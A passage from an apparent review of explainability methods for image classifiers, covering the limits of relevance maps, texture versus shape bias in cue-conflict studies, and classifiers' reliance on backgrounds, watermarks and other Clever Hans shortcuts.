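A propagation method can lose information about the later layers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to that unit's neighbour. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, the left and right shares are 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. If it all starts at the right unit, the shares after three layers are 0.496 and 0.504. The map is almost the same whichever unit the relevance came from, so the choice of class and the top layers hardly affect it.

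This happens when a rule passes on only positive shares, as the αβ rule does with α = 1 and β = 0. Real layers have more units and less even shares, so the effect will be weaker in some networks than in others. The setting α = 2 and β = 1, used for the network in 2016, also passes on negative shares, and the calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

The randomisation check is itself flawed, because its outcome depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the check because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image has a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained and a random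 network may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the weights are randomised. In its experiments, all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

The check also favours gradient maps over contribution maps. In the three-input example from the first section, the photographer's name was absent, so its contribution x · w is zero for any weight. Part of a contribution map therefore correctly stays the same after randomisation, while a gradient map changes everywhere. A method that returned pure noise would also pass, because its maps never resemble each other. Failing the check is a good reason to distrust a method on the kind of image tested, but passing it is weak evidence in the method's favour.

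### Does map quality depend on the architecture?

Hesse and colleagues ran their single-square test on several architectures. Attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16, and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50. Scores fell steadily as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also did worse on a wider ResNet-50. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales values within the network, raised the scores of all methods examined. Removing the bias terms as well raised nearly all of them further, plausibly because a bias contributes to the network's output without belonging to any pixel. More accurate models tended to have worse maps.

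BagNet-33 scored 0.797, compared with 0.255 for the best general-purpose method on ResNet-50. The test suits BagNet-33 unusually well, because blanking out one square at a time measures each square's separate effect, and BagNets are designed to add up separate effects. In the example of the two tufts of wool, the test would count as wrong a map that gives each tuft half the relevance, although that map is a reasonable account of the decision. Brendel and Bethge found that deeper networks combine distant evidence more than VGG-16 does. The lower scores of deep ResNets may therefore reflect more interaction between regions as well as poorer maps, and this test can't separate the two. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting features one at a time treats them as independent.

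In 2015, Samek and colleagues had found an apparently opposite relation to accuracy. As a network learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, its AOPC rose with its accuracy. The two results are compatible because theirs describes a single network during training, while the other compares trained networks of different designs. A trained network is also more confident than an untrained one, so its score can fall further.

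In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, one of the largest recent comparisons, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including newer transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Hesse and colleagues had found fairly stable rankings across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but those networks are older and the test was different.

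A random point hits the bounding box about 60% of the time, so Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution within the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for random maps. The table includes the windowed transformer Swin-B and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a linear form of attention that needs less computation. VarGrad measures how much adding noise to the image makes the gradient vary.

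| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

These numbers are similar to the outside-inside relevance ratio, and they show why one method is not enough to compare architectures. With input × gradient, the vision transformer seems to rely on the object much less than ResNet-50 does, but with Grad-CAM the two are nearly equal. EfficientViT-B2 ignores most of the background according to VarGrad, at least compared with the other transformers, but uses the most background of all four models according to Grad-CAM. The model and the images are the same in each column, so differences within a column come from the method.

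Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, can fail because it divides by a sum of higher-order derivatives that can come close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when attention connects all patches at once. They measured how much the map changes after a tiny change to the image. The average was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, though a few extreme images dominate the ViT-B/16 average. On Swin-B, which computes attention within local windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

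The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't separate architecture from size, because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. They also took absolute values of all maps, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. A high share of relevance inside the outline doesn't prove that a map is correct, because a classifier may use the background. They also measured faithfulness directly by changing random sets of 224 features and correlating the change in score with the relevance removed. The correlation was near zero for every method on every network, so it couldn't be used to distinguish the methods. Changing less than half a percent of the image at a time probably moves the score too little.

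*HiLRP* (2026) reports the same failure of this measure across 10 architectures and 14 methods, and finds no earlier method reliable on all families of vision transformer. It proposes a version of LRP meant to cover them all. Earlier versions conserve relevance only on plain transformers like the original ViT and have no rules for steps such as merging patches or shifting attention windows. The claim that the new version solves this comes from its developers, as do the 2015 results for LRP, and developers' benchmarks tend to favour their own methods.

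### What a fair comparison needs

Two classifiers should get the same attribution method with the same settings wherever their layers allow it. If the layers differ too much for that, a second method that ignores them, most obviously occlusion, can serve as a check. Occlusion took about 11 seconds per image in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, so 5,000 photographs would take about 15 hours per model. A difference in context use that appears in both kinds of map is much more credible than one that appears only under LRP.

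Map quality also has to be measured on the same photographs for each classifier, with the same share of the image removed, and as an improvement over removal in random order. It helps to report the result both raw and divided by the model's confidence, since the two can lead to different conclusions. Training for both classifiers should include images with missing regions. If one map is coarser, as the Fisher vector maps were, averaging the finer one down to the same resolution removes that difference. Training each architecture several times from different random starting weights shows how much its maps vary because of those weights alone.

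The most convincing control uses a cue whose effect is known. For example, one could add a copyright tag to a fifth of the horse photographs in both classifiers' training data, then remove the tag from test images and measure how far each classifier's horse score falls. If both scores depend on the tag but only one classifier's maps highlight it, the method is unsuitable for comparing these two models.

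## Cue-conflict images and the texture bias of convolutional networks

In 2016, Bach and colleagues attributed a deep network's success at classifying sheep mostly to its ability to model their exact shape, citing relevance along the animals' borders. Relevance maps alone couldn't confirm this explanation, because texture and shape occupy the same pixels. In 2018, two groups tested networks on altered images instead. One found that convolutional networks do not use an object's overall outline, and the other found that they classify mostly by texture.

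### Silhouettes, outlines and sawtooth edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's highest-scoring class matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40 images, and a lower one for the remaining 17.

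The overall result was nearly a tie, but manufactured objects and animals differed greatly. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. In 2011, Uijlings and colleagues had similarly concluded that a bag-of-words classifier recognised animals by their fur and rigid vehicles by their edges. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from Baker's group, summarises the experiment as showing that networks classified by texture, which is more than these counts support.

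The other experiments removed texture or altered the contour. The table shows how often the correct label was among VGG-19's five highest-scoring classes.

| Images | Correct label in the top five |
|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 |
| Silhouettes with rearranged parts | 5 of 6 |
| Silhouettes with sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 |

For 14 of the outline drawings, "envelope" was one of the network's top two predictions, probably because envelopes are also white with thin dark lines. The black silhouettes all have the same colour and no inner detail, so the network must have used their contours to get half of them right.

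The last two rows are the most informative. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and either rearranged their parts or replaced the smooth edges with jagged ones. People who viewed each image for one second recognised 23% of the rearranged silhouettes and 92% of the jagged ones, whereas the network did better on the rearranged ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network uses short stretches of contour but not their overall arrangement. However, six images are a small sample, and the jagged edges add a fine pattern as well as destroying the original contour. This pattern may have misled the network, which often classified the jagged silhouettes as curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

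### Combining the shape of one class with the texture of another

Outline drawings and silhouettes look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, which could explain much of a network's trouble with them. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore created cue-conflict images that look more like photographs. They used style transfer, which combines the contents of one picture with the surface appearance of another.

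Style transfer can create an image of a cat with elephant skin by passing a picture of each through a trained convolutional network. It keeps the network's filter responses at each position in the cat picture. For the elephant skin, it keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions and stored in Gram matrices. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble the elephant skin's.

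Suppose two filters have responses of 1, 0, 2 and 2, 0, 1 at three positions. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 1 · 2 + 0 · 0 + 2 · 1 = 4. Rearranging the three positions leaves the entry at 4, so the matrix discards the layout, much as a Fisher vector does.

The images cover 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, Geirhos and his co-authors collected three textures and ten photographs of objects on a white background. An animal's texture is a patch of its skin or fur. A bottle has no characteristic surface, so its "texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side. The team kept only photographs and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

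The cue-conflict set contains five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the 1,000 ImageNet classes were mapped to the same 16 categories.

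Shape bias is the share of shape matches among the decisions that match either the shape or the texture. If a network's decisions match the shape in 150 of 1,200 images, the texture in 600 and neither in 450, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 600) = 20%.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

All four networks favoured texture, though AlexNet did so only moderately. The deeper ResNet-152, the very small SqueezeNet and a ResNet-101 trained on a different dataset, Open Images, also favoured texture. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

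### Training on stylised images

To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, but most of the object's contours remained. After training on these images, a BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches reached only 10% top-5 accuracy, compared with 79% for ResNet-50, so small patches were no longer enough to classify the images.

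Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it normally relies on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet.

They also tested how training on stylised images affected accuracy and robustness. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. Detection means finding and labelling objects in VOC 2007 photographs. Corruption error measures mistakes on images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather, so lower is better.

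| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on a mix of stylised and ordinary images helped, but the network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, did not have a lower corruption error than the ordinary network. It was more robust to noise but less robust to blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. The gains from mixing could equally be due to more varied training images or to a stronger use of shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that stylisation can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

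### Augmentation, training objective and architecture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith examined how ordinary training might cause texture bias. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of copies of a smaller letter, with the task of naming either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning shape.

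Standard ImageNet training takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and enlarges it. Many crops of a sheep photograph therefore contain fleece but only part of the sheep's outline, which makes texture more reliable evidence than shape. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

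Altering the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Matches shape (%) | Matches texture (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
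| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The final network favours shape without training on any stylised images, though its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The share of images on which its answer matches the shape more than tripled, so its higher shape-bias score is not due only to worse texture recognition.

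The training objective mattered less than these changes. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to produce similar features for different altered versions of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for the comparable standard network. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, which suggests the alterations were the main cause. Training a network to predict how far an image has been rotated raised the shape bias to 32.3%, almost entirely because the network matched texture less often. Its shape matches rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

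Architecture also had small effects. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%. However, among 16 strong ImageNet models trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

A network with a low shape bias can still encode information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal features for cue-conflict images. Using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Guessing would be correct in 6.25% of cases. Both networks lost some of the shape information between these features and the final score.

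### Transformers and models trained with captions

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with one ResNet, all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The transformers had a higher shape bias. Attention alone is probably not the cause, since local attention made no such difference in ResNet-50. Patches, attention across the whole image or model size may explain the result.

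Tuli and colleagues also checked whether the models fail on the same images as people. If two observers have accuracies p and q and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the images. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of the images, κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

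By this measure, the transformers were closer to people than the ResNet was. But when the team also compared which wrong category each observer chose, the ResNet was closer. Fine-tuning on altered images, similar to those in the table above, raised the ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less like people's, so a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee more human-like classification.

Some later models, including the CLIP models and the very large transformer discussed earlier, show a far stronger shape bias than the networks of 2018. But one of the CLIP models lost much of its shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the features of three OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP, fixed and trained only a last layer on ImageNet. They likewise found no consistent preference for shape on cue-conflict images.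 Both results suggest that ImageNet labels themselves push a model towards texture, even when its features come from captions.

### What is wrong with the images and the score

Burgert and colleagues object to three features of the original experiment. The first is that the textures carry colour and contours. A "chair" texture shows many chairs, and parts of them remain recognisable when style transfer applies it to a boat, so a network that classifies the result as "chair" may be using the shape of those parts. Kim and colleagues found supporting evidence. Across classes, networks' accuracy at identifying the supposed texture in cue-conflict images correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain only shape.

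Their second objection is that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over all positions receives more texture evidence. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits this objection: when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Baker's similar images had produced the near tie of 23 to 17.

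Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the icons steered people towards shape, because each icon showed a category's silhouette. Participants told to choose the texture used the same icons, so their answers can't rule this out. In Baker's experiments, people wrote down their answers and still recognised the jagged silhouettes, but those images contained no competing texture.

The human score of 95.9% may also partly reflect textures that people couldn't recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Style transfer also gives no control over how strongly each class appears. In one image, an elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable.

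One problem with the scoring is that shape bias doesn't reflect how often a model matches either cue. A model that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which labels are permitted. With all 1,000 classes permitted, the highest-scoring class matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, on average across many convolutional networks. With a restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the restricted list.

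Kim and colleagues propose replacing the cue-conflict images with 6,000 images that show only shape or only texture, in classes that people find easy to recognise. They score a model by the reciprocal of the correct label's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 1/2. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 scores almost equally on shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

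This result weakens the claim of a strong texture bias, but the new test uses ten classes chosen for their shape and ten for their texture, so the balance between shape and texture depends on that choice. The test also measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, which is not quite the same as measuring which cue determines the classification when the two conflict. Even on these images, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rank the correct class first for 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes.

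The cue a network prefers in cue-conflict images may not be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Experiments that remove one cue from ordinary photographs have given conflicting results about whether shape or texture matters more.

### Do the results contradict the 2016 comparison?

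Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating relevance on a contour as evidence that the network uses the whole outline. The BagNet heatmaps had already weakened that inference. VGG-19 still recognised silhouettes after Baker and colleagues rearranged their parts, so in an ordinary network, too, short pieces of contour can support a class without forming the right outline. The 2016 maps therefore fit Baker's account of local contours, but they do not support the claim that the network modelled the animal's exact shape.

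Bach and colleagues compared a network with a Fisher vector classifier, while Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people. A network can use contours more than a Fisher vector classifier does but less than people do.

The choice of network probably matters as well. The 2016 comparison used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, which had the highest shape bias of the four networks tested in 2018. CaffeNet was fine-tuned on VOC using crops that kept most of each picture. VOC also has a single class for dogs, whereas ImageNet has many breeds that are hard to tell apart without texture. The crops and the broader classes would both favour shape, although none of these studies measured the shape bias of the fine-tuned network.

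CaffeNet's relevance maps for sheep are difficult to explain. They showed relevance on the border of the sheep and none on the wool, although Baker and colleagues found the least evidence of shape use for animals. The network's low input resolution may have hidden the wool, or two photographs may be too few to draw a conclusion from. One could test whether the network ignored the wool by replacing it in many sheep photographs, leaving the border intact, and measuring how far the score falls.

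## Backgrounds and watermarks in deep networks

Bach and colleagues concluded in 2016 that deep networks rely on the object and ignore its surroundings, including copyright text. Researchers can test this claim by replacing a background or watermark without changing the object. Later work found that deep networks use both backgrounds and watermarks. How much they use them depends heavily on training, even when the architecture stays the same.

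### Sorting relevance maps into strategies

The first counterexample was the 2016 network itself, which recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image border. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same small size and shape, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically easier.
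3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect the groups that are most clearly separate.

Spectral clustering starts from the similarity between every pair of maps. A simple version uses a matrix with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's similarity elsewhere. The number of eigenvalues close to zero suggests the number of groups. Suppose maps A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, while all other pairs have 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large gap between the second and third, called an eigengap, suggests two groups. For the aeroplane maps, large eigengaps showed that the network used several distinct strategies, one of which was to rely on the padding.

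SpRAy clusters the relevance maps rather than the photographs, so it can group two pictures that look different if the classifier used the same evidence in both. Since it compares small maps of whole images, it is probably best at finding artefacts that recur in the same place, such as padding or a tag in a corner. A person still has to work out what each group means. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) write in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this took too much manual work for a dataset as large as ImageNet, so they automated more of it.

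Researchers call a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor if it gets the right answer from an accidental regularity in the data. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Anders and colleagues note that such artefacts almost always appear alongside genuine features of the class, which weakens the artefacts' influence and makes them harder to detect.

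The 2016 network made little use of the copyright tag on horse photographs, but other neural networks have learned to use it. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) examined a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The paper drew many sets of weights, computed a relevance map for each, and took the 5th percentile of the values at every pixel. A pixel that is still highly relevant in the resulting map has high relevance under about 95% of the weight sets. In a horse photograph, the tag was still highly relevant. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) also found relevance on the tag with high certainty in a VOC 2007 photograph. Both results come from maps of example images, but they suggest that the 2016 network made little use of the tag because of its training, not because it was a neural network.

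### Watermarks in ImageNet

Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, which researchers had linked to the class "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested whether watermarks affected other classes too. They placed a random string of seven Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or seven digits, somewhere on each of 998 ImageNet images. They compared the class scores of marked and unmarked images in 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including the transformers ViT and BEiT.

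The measure for each class was the probability that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means that the watermark makes no consistent difference, and 1 means that every marked image scores higher than every unmarked one. Chinese watermarks produced much higher values than the other scripts. Latin characters had the most effect on classes like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is reasonable evidence. Chinese characters affected classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing.

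In nearly all the networks, some class scores were sensitive to Chinese watermarks, including as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores in GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet also had the lowest outside-inside relevance ratio of the three networks in the 2016 comparison, so a network can have a low ratio and still be sensitive to an artefact.

A watermark can change a class's score without changing the classification. If it raises the "carton" score from −5 to −2 in every image, the measure can reach 1 even though another class wins with a score of 12. But Bykov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Li and others in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to the ImageNet evaluation images lowered model performance by 10.6% on average.

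Watermark sensitivity can also carry over to new tasks. Bykov and colleagues kept the features of a DenseNet-161 fixed and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, another set of object photographs. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese characters greatly reduced the new classifier's sensitivity, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, however, that existing methods for reducing reliance on such features work in some cases and fail in others, and proposes a score for how strongly each neuron depends on them.

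### Useful and misleading context

In many places, though not everywhere, grass is real evidence that a photograph shows a sheep, unlike a watermark. If 90% of sheep photographs and 30% of other photographs contain grass, its presence triples the odds of a sheep. Its absence divides the odds by seven, because 10% of sheep photographs lack grass, compared with 70% of the others.

Photographs taken inside barns may never show grass, whether or not they contain sheep. The absence of grass then doesn't help determine whether a sheep is present, but a classifier trained on the first set would still treat it as strong evidence against one. The same feature can therefore be legitimate evidence in one setting and misleading in another. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives similar examples, such as a sailing boat on a trailer, or a husky without snow when a network distinguishes huskies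 from wolves mainly by the snow.

Anders and colleagues accept that whether a feature counts as an artefact often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. Removing context can also make classification harder, since the model may need the background when the object is blurred or distorted.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to measure how much networks use the background. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each.

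Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which could lower accuracy on their own. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two altered versions of each image, one with a background from another photograph of the same class and one with a background from a photograph of a random class. Both have the same kinds of edges, so the difference in accuracy, called the background gap, measures the effect of the background's class. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the ImageNet photographs that belong to the nine classes.

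| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The two networks are almost equally accurate on the original photographs and on random backgrounds, but the one trained on nine classes benefits much more from a matching background. Both have the same architecture, so training caused the difference.

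Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Training with 144 narrower classes instead of nine reduced it by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it. Still, the result supports Lapuschkin and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining on ImageNet was a main reason the 2016 network focused on objects.

Across five architectures trained on ImageNet, the gap was largest for the least accurate network (13.6 points) and smallest for ResNet-50 (6.0 points). The most accurate network had a gap of 7.8 points. More accurate networks were generally better at classifying images from the background alone, but their accuracy also fell less when the background was misleading. They seem to extract more information from both the object and the background.

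The paper reports that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly, but this figure may be too high. It counts every image that the network classified correctly at first and misclassified after the object was pasted onto a random background. Rough edges or a misleading new background may have caused some of these errors, so the network may not have needed the original background in those cases.

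Changing the background could make the network misclassify 87.5% of the objects. This is a worst-case figure, based on a search for a background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds made the network rely less on them. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs, though it did worse on the originals. In two example images, its relevance maps also highlighted more of the object, consistent with the deliberate change in training.

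A background that carries no information is hard to find. Black pixels, for example, are common in some kinds of photograph and rare in others. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore uses three controls: black, white, and noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, roughly as in natural photographs. It reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance.

### Noise on the object or around it

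The ImageNet-9 study mainly tested convolutional networks. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared ResNets with vision transformers on 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has a mask that follows each object's outline, so it excludes the background that a bounding box would include in its corners. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer, after which every network classified more than 90% of the test images correctly.

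The researchers then added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and with ten repetitions per image. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A positive value means that noise on the object does more harm. Dividing by the largest difference possible for that average makes networks with different overall resistance to noise comparable. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, RFS is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. With 95% and 85%, the difference is half as large, but RFS is higher, at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because two accuracies that average 90% can't differ by more than 20 points.

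Neither transformers nor ResNets consistently focused more on the object. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets, but their RFS rose as the noise became stronger, while the RFS of ResNets hardly changed. Transformers also kept more of their accuracy when the background was plain grey, and only transformers lost no accuracy on such images after their last layer was retrained on them.

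Training again made a large difference. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, had the lowest RFS. SimCLR had the next lowest, and CLIP models also had lower RFS than comparable networks trained with labels. Among the transformers, DeiT had much lower RFS than ViT. The two differ mainly in training. DeiT was trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, with heavy alterations, while ViT was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

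Sensitivity to the background also depended on the object's class. For ships and birds, several networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. Their relevance maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. In 2016, the deep network's outside-inside ratios for boats and birds were below its average. Later deep networks evidently use such backgrounds, although the ships in RIVAL10 are ocean liners and container vessels, which seldom appear away from water.

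### Where noise and relevance maps disagree

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped the object's mask. The overlap was similar for all groups of networks, even though their RFS differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets and DeiTs had comparatively high overlap but low RFS. Judging by the maps alone, a researcher would have concluded that these networks focus on the object at least as much as the others do.

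Four other ways of comparing maps with masks did not produce a consistent ranking of the networks either. One of them selects the pixels that hold 75% of the total relevance and measures how much of the object they cover. Ships and birds scored well on this measure, although the other measures showed poor alignment for them. Small objects are easier to cover, and a map can cover the whole object while also highlighting much of the background.

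The disagreement between networks doesn't show which method is right. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, and earlier tests of attribution methods showed that these maps can produce a different ranking of architectures than other maps do. In the noise test, background noise may disrupt a network's processing of the object even if the original background was not evidence for the class. Grey and swapped backgrounds change the image in other ways, so a difference that appears in all these tests would be more convincing than one that appears only with noise.

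### Artefacts in models trained without labels

Many recent classifiers start from a model that learned general features without class labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied such models before they were adapted to a particular task. These models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained why a model represents two images as similar.

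The similarity score is the sum, over all features, of the feature's value in one image times its value in the other. If a "text" feature is 3 in both images and a "truck" feature is 1 in one and 2 in the other, the similarity is 3 · 3 + 1 · 2 = 11, and the text feature contributes 9 of the 11. A version of LRP called BiLRP traces each product back to a pair of regions, one in each image.

One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. BiLRP showed that the model represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both contained text-like annotations. A classifier built on its features reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But all the positive images came from one collection, while most of the negative ones came from another. On negative images from the same collection as the positives, the classifier wrongly reported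 COVID-19 in 10 of 25 cases (40%), a serious problem that the overall accuracy hid. With so few images, the exact rate is uncertain.

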